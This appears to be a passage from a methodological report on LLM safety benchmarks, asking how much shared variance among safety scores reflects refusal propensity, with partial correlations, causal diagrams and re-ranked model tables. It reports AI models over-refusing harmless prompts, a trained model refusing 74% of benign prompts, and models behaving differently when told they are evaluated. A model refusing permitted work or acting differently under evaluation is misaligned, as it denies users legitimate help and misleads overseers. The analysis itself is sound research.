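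Impossible predictions like this are the easiest warning sign to spot. Another is a curve in the plot of residuals against benign refusal, where the points should scatter evenly around zero. An analyst can then add a squared term to the regression, use ranks, or replace percentages with ability estimates from item response theory, which spread out the scores near 100%.

Ceiling effects are a problem even when the relationship with refusal is linear. If nearly every model passes a test, the few remaining differences may be mostly noise, and the test will correlate weakly with refusal and with everything else. The 24 models' aiXamine safety scores span only 14 points, and 11 are above 95. On the new harmful prompts, the same models span almost 48 points. When scores are as close together as aiXamine's, a low correlation with refusal is weak evidence that refusal has no effect on the behaviour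 the test is supposed to measure.

### Few models, and fewer independent ones

To calculate the confidence intervals above, one converts the partial correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 4), where n is the number of models, and converts the two results back to correlations. With 24 models, the interval excludes zero only if the partial correlation is at least 0.41 in either direction. With 134 models, 0.17 is enough. Controlling for capability as well as refusal would reduce the effective sample size by one, changing the 4 to a 5.

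The formula wrongly assumes that every model is an independent observation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 variants of one model trained with different settings. Correlations between pairs of variants ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, with a median of 0.90. By a standard formula for clustered samples, five models that similar provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The five Qwen 3.5 models differ in size and are probably less alike, but they are certainly not five independent observations.

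The 24 models in SSP-Bench come from eight developers. If they carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval around the partial correlation of 0.83 would widen from 0.64–0.93 to 0.21–0.97. The larger pool is less affected. If its 134 models carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval around 0.79 would be 0.60–0.90. Even models from different developers may not be independent, because companies build on one another's models. The pool that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started from included models by Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that were all modified from Meta's Llama.

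Differences between model families can also hide or reverse a relation that holds within each family. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, violations and refusals of harmless instructions were almost unrelated across all 72 models (−0.10), but the rank correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. In both families, models that committed fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, as the refusal explanation predicts, but differences between families masked this in the full pool. Holding benign refusal constant across the 72 models would have removed almost nothing from the violation scores, and might have led a reader to conclude that refusal was irrelevant.

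Similarly, the correlation between safety and benign refusal in the aiXamine scores is −0.07 with the Qwen 3.5 models included and 0.55 without them.

An analyst can detect such effects by recalculating with one developer left out at a time. Subtracting each family's average from its models' scores removes every difference between families, leaving only the relation within families. This requires several models per family and also discards any real differences in safety between developers. Resampling whole developers gives a better confidence interval than resampling single models.

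### Controls tied to the scores by construction

Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering and on HarmBench by refusing. This difference is not itself a problem, because reversing a control's scoring changes the sign of both its correlations and leaves their product the same. It is a problem when part of the negative correlation between the tests comes from how researchers built or scored them.

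If the same judge model mistakes hedged answers for refusals on both the safety benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard, holding the OR-Bench-Hard score constant would remove this shared error along with the shared refusal. The analyst would then overestimate how much of the correlation between safety scores is due to refusal. Scoring OR-Bench-Hard's harmless prompts with a different judge would show how large this effect is.

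The choice of prompts is another source, because OR-Bench-Hard makes the large models used to select its prompts look stricter than they are. This is less of a worry for the HarmBench calculation, because two of those models, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are not in the later study's pool.

The worst control is a refusal rate that includes harmful prompts, because it would remove the effect of harm recognition along with that of readiness to refuse. The partial correlation would then fall towards zero whatever the reason for the refusals.

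### Residuals and factor models

Residuals have the advantage of giving every model its own adjusted score. On the new SSP-Bench prompts, the straight line predicts that a model with GPT-5's benign refusal rate of 7.2% will respond safely to about 84% of harmful prompts. GPT-5 responded safely to 96.9%, about 13 points more than its benign refusal rate would suggest. But the method assumes that a single test measures refusal propensity perfectly. If the test is unreliable, every adjusted score still partly reflects refusal propensity.

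A factor model can avoid this. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which combine regression with factor analysis. An analyst would collect scores from several tests made up only of harmless prompts, such as OR-Bench, OKTest and the safe part of XSTest, and estimate a refusal factor from what the scores have in common. This would mostly remove errors specific to one test. The analyst would then estimate how strongly each safety score depends on that factor, and whether the safety scores still correlate after accounting for it.

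The refusal strictness factor found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would be a poor control, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench themselves largely define it. The two benchmarks have loadings of 0.92 and 0.90 on the single dimension fitted to all the replies. The product of these loadings is 0.83, about 93% of the benchmarks' correlation of 0.89, compared with 58% when OR-Bench-Hard is the control. The comparison is rough because the loadings come from a separate fit. Most of the difference comes from using the factor to explain the same scores it was derived from.

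Fitting a factor model also takes more data than computing residuals. With 24 language models from eight developers, the estimates would be too unstable to be useful, and it is more honest to report a partial correlation with a wide interval. The method becomes practical with 134 models, although only one of the tests run on that pool clearly rewards answering harmless requests.

Either method works on a whole suite. In the eight-benchmark study, holding OR-Bench-Hard constant would leave 21 correlations among the other seven benchmarks. If refusal were the only thing the seven had in common, all 21 should fall close to zero after a correction for unreliability. The correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer would be an interesting test, since the factor the two define is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. This calculation needs only the released replies and scores.

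### Existing adjustments for refusal

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used partial correlations to study how often pairs of models fail on the same questions in ten benchmarks. It held constant how capable the two models were and how much they differed in capability, but not how readily they refused.

The closest published adjustment, in an appendix to *SLIM* (2026), changes the score itself. *SLIM* studies methods for merging several models into one, and it originally measured safety only by refusals of harmful prompts. The appendix averages the refusal rate on 749 harmful prompts with the compliance rate on 940 harmless ones, then re-ranks the 11 merging methods. This average is a rescaled version of Youden's J, and a method that refuses everything scores 50 instead of 100. The new ranking is fairer, but it does not show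 whether scores on different safety tests would still agree among models with the same benign refusal rate.

Averaging can hide the pattern that a partial correlation depends on. The mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18 under their normal scoring, so their average combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scoring so that refusals raised the score, the mean correlation rose to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen prompts could reproduce the models' ranking on the combined score more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79). The average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed is more coherent, but a model scores highest on it by refusing everything.

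## Interpreting and reporting what remains

Holding benign refusal constant makes a safety score more accurate if the part removed was error, but less accurate if it reflected actual safety. The partial correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is 0.79 in either case, so choosing between these interpretations requires a causal argument and, if possible, an experiment.

### Two causal readings

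On one view, refusal propensity inflates safety scores. When a model refuses to discuss killing weeds, the refusal protects nobody. If the same tendency makes the model refuse HarmBench prompts, it passes them for a reason that has little to do with harm.

```
harm recognition   --> safety scores
refusal propensity --> safety scores
refusal propensity --> refusals of harmless requests
```

In this diagram, refusal propensity is a confounder. It makes two safety scores correlate even though neither test is meant to measure it, and removing it leaves a purer measure of harm recognition.

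The opposing view is that models avoid doing harm by refusing. If a model refuses to write a phishing email, the user doesn't get the email, whatever caused the refusal.

```
safety training    --> refusal propensity
refusal propensity --> less harmful output --> safety scores
refusal propensity --> refusals of harmless requests
```

Here refusal propensity is a mediator, a step through which safety training has its effect. Holding it constant removes the effect the test is supposed to detect.

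Which diagram fits depends on what the model would have written if it had not refused. The chemistry experiment with DrugAgent suggests that this varies between models. On the same 50 requests, harmful replies rose sharply when the agent made GPT-5.2 refuse less, but not when it made GPT-6-Luna refuse less. The mediator diagram fits GPT-5.2 better, and the confounder diagram fits GPT-6-Luna better. However, the agent changed more than the refusal rate, so neither comparison isolates the effect of refusing less.

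Whether to remove refusals from a score also depends on what the score is for. A buyer who wants to know how much harmful text a model will produce should leave them in. A researcher who wants to know whether a good HarmBench score predicts careful handling of personal data should take them out, because a model's tendency to refuse blunt requests is a poor guide to how it summarises medical records.

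Both diagrams leave out the effect of poor harm recognition on refusals of harmless requests. Adjusting safety scores for those refusals therefore removes some of the variation in harm recognition, whichever view is right.

### Parallels in human testing

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Test designers counter it with reverse-keyed items. An extraversion scale might include both "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet", and count disagreement with the second statement as a sign of extraversion. Someone who agrees with everything then scores near the middle.

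Harmless prompts can do the same for refusal. The method works best when there are equal numbers of the two kinds of item and they differ only in direction. Safety suites usually meet neither condition, because they contain many more tests of harmful requests and take their harmless prompts from other sources.

Social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself favourably, is harder to remove. Researchers can measure it with a separate scale and subtract it, but this can also remove real conscientiousness, because conscientious people also give flattering answers about keeping promises. Correcting safety scores for benign refusal has the same problem if the developers who train most carefully against harm also produce the models that refuse most.

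Another remedy is to change the questions. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, had undergraduates reword existing personality items in more neutral language. The new items produced less socially desirable responding, while the inventory kept most of its reliability and its five-factor structure. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* reports that neutral wording also removed higher-order factors, the broad factors that link supposedly separate traits. Safety researchers could similarly rewrite tests so that a bare refusal scores lower than a safe and useful answer. If the common factor among safety scores then disappeared, it would have come largely from the old tests rewarding refusal.

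Another danger of statistical adjustment is that once an analyst removes what one variable shares with another, it is hard to know what the remainder measures. *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) describes this as the most important danger and the least appreciated. For example, reactive aggression (a response to provocation) and proactive aggression (unprovoked and for gain) typically correlate at 0.60 to 0.80. Researchers often remove one from the other and then draw conclusions about "reactive aggression", but in the paper's data from 696 prison inmates, the adjusted scores bore little resemblance to the originals.

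Adjustment changes a score more when the score correlates more strongly with the control. If that correlation is r, the adjusted score correlates with the original at √(1 − r²). For HarmBench adjusted for OR-Bench-Hard, the adjusted and original scores correlate at only 0.64.

The adjusted score is also less reliable, because the adjustment removes only reliable variance and leaves the random error. Lynam and colleagues give the example of two scales that each have a reliability of 0.80. The adjusted scores have a reliability of 0.73 if the scales correlate at 0.50, and 0.54 if they correlate at 0.75. By the same arithmetic, a HarmBench score with a reliability of 0.90 would drop to about 0.75 after adjustment for OR-Bench-Hard.

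Expert judgement is not much help in working out what is left of a safety score after adjusting for refusal. In *Perils of partialing*, researchers in clinical, social and personality psychology predicted how adjusted measures, such as anxiety with depression removed, would correlate with basic personality traits, and overall they did poorly. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, warn that partialing has many undesirable consequences when the predictors are correlated, as safety and refusal scores are.

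Adjustment clearly works in some cases. Lynam and colleagues recount a classic one from 1941, in which a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better after an adjustment for verbal ability. Candidates had to read the instructions, so the test had partly measured reading. The conclusion was safe because the researcher could compare the raw and adjusted scores against an outside criterion, flying. Safety benchmarks have no agreed outside criterion. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and they criticise the habit of treating refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. Without a record of harm done in use, nobody can check whether a refusal-adjusted score predicts that harm better than the raw score does.

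### Changing refusal deliberately

An experiment that makes a model refuse more can at least show whether refusal drives the scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran one while testing ways to detect models that behave differently under evaluation. They used a system prompt to tell each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave it 196 standard HarmBench requests.

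When the instruction applied to every request, estimated HarmBench ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, the unit of ability in item response theory, and by as much as 3.94. On a prompt with a discrimination of 1 that a model passes half the time, a rise of 1.69 lifts the chance of passing to 84%. Abilities across models are assumed to have a standard deviation of about 1, so a rise of this size would move a model from the middle of the pool to roughly the top 5%.

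The researchers also used a statistic that flags improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. They set it to flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 35% of the runs in which models were told to be cautious, and only about a fifth under two of the three wordings they tried. Most of the instructed models therefore looked like naturally stricter models. This suggests that HarmBench ability doesn't distinguish an instruction to be cautious from whatever makes other models score well. But the experiment included no harmless prompts, so it cannot show how much of the gain came with extra over-refusal. The system-prompt experiments on XSTest and OR-Bench tested both harmful and harmless prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts rose in both, by very different amounts from model to model.

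Training a model to refuse gives a stronger test. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to refuse a narrow class of requests, those for political propaganda, manipulation and targeted persuasion. They used about 40,000 such requests paired with refusals, and no harmless examples. The table shows the results after four passes through the data.

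| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe replies, average of HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The model's training examples included only political requests, yet its unsafe replies fell to almost zero on three benchmarks about crime, weapons and other general harms. It would rank near the top of a leaderboard built on those three, but it also refused three-quarters of the harmless prompts. In a rough signal detection estimate that treats every safe reply as a refusal, sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.7 to 2.3 and the refusal threshold (c) falls from 0.7 to −1.8. The whole gain in safety could therefore have come from a lower threshold, without the model getting better at recognizing harm.

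This is the best evidence so far that changing refusal propensity can raise several safety scores at once. It does not show that the mediator view is wrong, because the trained model did produce less harmful text.

López-Ávila and colleagues then tried to teach the model to distinguish harmless prompts from ones it should refuse. They wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one of each kind. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks the model to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. In a milder version of the training, adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts cut refusals of harmless prompts in 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the prompts meant to be refused fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.9, so this time the model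 got better at telling the two kinds apart. Most of the refusals that the extra data removed were mistakes by the researchers' own definition of what to refuse. Many people would regard the request to condemn the Border Force's enforcement as ordinary political argument, and López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is a choice about values.

The improvement was mostly limited to the trained subject. In a related comparison, the matched harmless prompts cut refusals in the held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2% and unsafe replies on the general benchmarks hardly changed. The models had become readier to refuse on subjects other than politics without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones there. If other training works the same way, refusal propensity would account for most of what different safety benchmarks have in common.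 This is a hypothesis worth testing on larger models, since the evidence covers only one topic and two small models.

### Averaging tests that pull in opposite directions

A typical composite gives points for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. As a result, the mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, compared with 0.78 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed. Averaging the three without reversing OR-Bench-Hard therefore cancels much of the variation. With each ability scaled to a variance of 1, the published correlations imply that this average has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.85 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed.

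Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the cancellation as a fault because it leaves a composite with no coherent meaning. In an average of all eight of their benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard also made the ranking easier to reproduce from 25 random prompts (the rank correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82). But the cancellation mostly removes strictness, which is a loss if the aim is to measure strictness but is the purpose of reverse-keyed items if the aim is to measure harm recognition. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard would then be like giving a respondent credit for agreeing with both "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet".

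However, the usual average is a poor reverse-keyed scale because two of its three tests reward refusal. By the same calculation, it still correlates at 0.73 with the strictness score obtained by reversing OR-Bench-Hard. Giving OR-Bench-Hard half of the total weight lowers the correlation to 0.09. Adding one over-refusal test to a suite of seven refusal tests therefore does not balance the suite.

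### Re-ranking the SSP-Bench models

Subtracting the benign refusal rate from the safety rate gives the two rates equal weight. The table shows this difference for the 24 models that Deniz and colleagues tested on SSP-Bench. It is a form of Youden's J, except that safe answers to harmful prompts count as successes along with refusals.

| New rank | Model | Safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Difference | Rank by safety alone |
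|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma-3-4B | 91.4% | 0.4% | 91.0 | 12 |
| 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 90.1 | 10 |
| 3 | Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 90.0 | 11 |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% | 89.7 | 9 |
| 5 | gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 12.7% | 86.7 | 1 |
| 6 | Gemma-3-27B | 85.5% | 0.3% | 85.2 | 14 |
| 7 | Gemma-3-12B | 84.4% | 0.4% | 84.0 | 15 |
| 8 | Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 83.0 | 3 |
| 9 | Qwen3.5-122B | 98.9% | 16.4% | 82.5 | 4 |
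| 10 | Gemma-4-26B | 81.4% | 1.5% | 79.9 | 16 |
| 11 | Gemma-4-31B | 80.0% | 2.0% | 78.0 | 17 |
| 12 | Qwen3.5-35B | 98.6% | 21.1% | 77.5 | 6= |
| 13 | Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7% | 21.3% | 77.4 | 5 |
| 14 | Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6% | 21.3% | 77.3 | 6= |
| 15 | Phi-4 | 86.7% | 10.8% | 75.9 | 13 |
| 16 | gpt-oss-20b | 97.1% | 21.8% | 75.3 | 8 |
| 17 | Grok 3 | 72.0% | 1.6% | 70.4 | 18 |
| 18= | Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 68.2 | 21 |
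| 18= | Grok 4.1 | 68.8% | 0.6% | 68.2 | 20 |
| 20 | DeepSeek-R1 | 69.9% | 2.3% | 67.6 | 19 |
| 21 | Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 67.1 | 2 |
| 22 | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 64.1 | 22 |
| 23 | Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0.0% | 55.5 | 23 |
| 24 | Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 1.3% | 50.4 | 24 |

Claude 3.5 falls from second place to 21st, and Gemma-3-4B rises from twelfth to first. The models at the bottom hardly move, because they refuse few harmless prompts and so the subtraction lowers their scores only slightly.

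The new ranking is no more correct than the old one, because it treats an unsafe reply to a harmful prompt as exactly as bad as a refusal of a harmless one. Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 tie on this measure, although DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe replies to 30% of the harmful prompts and Claude 3.5 to fewer than 1%. Few hospitals or schools would consider the two models equally suitable.

The ranking also doesn't measure how good the answers are, because any substantive attempt at a harmless prompt counts as a success, even if it is wrong. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-1B rank first and second, but they have the two lowest scores of the 24 models on SSP-Bench's factual questions, 74.2% and 46.4%. Being less capable can also help a model on harmful prompts. When asked how someone might word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators don't remove them, Gemma-3-27B explained specific ways around the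 filters and failed, while Gemma-3-1B gave vague advice about phrasing and passed.

Errors in the data matter even more. The four Gemma-3 models were apparently tested on different harmful prompts from the other models, and without them Claude 4.5 comes first. Among the 19 models in both tables, using the safety rates from the paper's comparison of judges moves Claude 3.5 from 16th to 11th and Gemma-3-27B from fourth to last. Even with perfect data, the limited numbers of prompts would leave a margin of error of about two points either way on GPT-5's difference, and only 1.3 points separate the first four models in the table.

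### Alternatives to a single difference

The simplest alternative is to print the safety rate and the benign refusal rate side by side, which is close to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' advice to report distinct abilities separately. The two rates don't always give a ranking, but they can rule models out. Leaving aside the Gemma-3 models, 13 of the other 20 are worse on both measures than another model. A buyer who cares only about these two rates can limit the choice to the remaining seven: gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemma-4-26B, Grok 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. Claude 3.5 is ruled out because gpt-oss-120b was safer by about one prompt in 1,768 and its benign refusal rate was 20 points lower. The safety difference is so small that the useful comparison is the gap in refusals.

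Matched prompts, like those in *RefusalBench*, improve the two numbers by separating reluctance about a subject from recognition of harm. They also let an evaluator count how often a model handles both prompts in a pair correctly. The rates that López-Ávila and colleagues report imply that their model did so on 59 to 67% of the held-out pairs before the extra training and on 84 to 88% after it. The drawbacks are that someone has to write and check every pair, and that the results depend on the writer's view of where the line between harmful and harmless requests belongs.

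Another option is to compare safety at a fixed benign refusal rate, much as doctors compare screening tests at the same false alarm rate. Sometimes two models already have similar rates. Claude 4.5 refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 93.2% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4o refused 3.9% and responded safely to 68.0%, so readiness to refuse cannot explain the gap in safety. For other models, an analyst has to estimate how safety would change if the refusal threshold moved. The next table gives these estimates for a benign refusal rate of 5%, using the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory.

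| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safe on harmful prompts | Estimated safety at 5% benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 99.4% | 98% |
| Claude 4.5 | 3.2% | 93.2% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 7.2% | 96.9% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 0.4% | 68.6% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.2% | 99.3% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 68.0% | 72% |

Such estimates can be fragile. The one for Grok 4 rests on about three refusals among 684 harmless prompts, and six refusals would lower it to 89%. It also describes a stricter version of Grok 4 that may not exist. It would be better to measure directly, by running each model under several system prompts, from permissive to strict, and recording its safety rate where it refuses 5% of benign prompts. This measurement suits research on harm recognition, but a buyer needs to know how the model behaves with the settings it will have in use.

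If someone needs a single number, the remaining option is to add the unsafe rate and the benign refusal rate using stated weights. Let k be the weight on the unsafe rate when the weight on the benign refusal rate is 1. The plain difference implicitly sets k to 1. The best model has the lowest weighted total. Among the 20 models left after excluding Gemma-3, that is gpt-oss-120b for k above about 2.2, GPT-5 for k between 1.1 and 2.2, and Claude 4.5 for k between 0.14 and 1.1.

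The right k depends on how bad each error is and how often each kind of request arrives. For a service that receives 100 harmless but risky-sounding requests for every harmful one, gpt-oss-120b is the best choice only if one unsafe reply does as much damage as 220 wrongful refusals. That figure may be far too low for a model that helps with laboratory work on pathogens, and far too high for a homework assistant, where a typical unsafe reply might be an insult.

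Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by severity and real-world prevalence, and stating whose values the judgements of harm reflect. Their example shows that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once prevalence is included. Few publishers could set such weights from existing benchmarks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.
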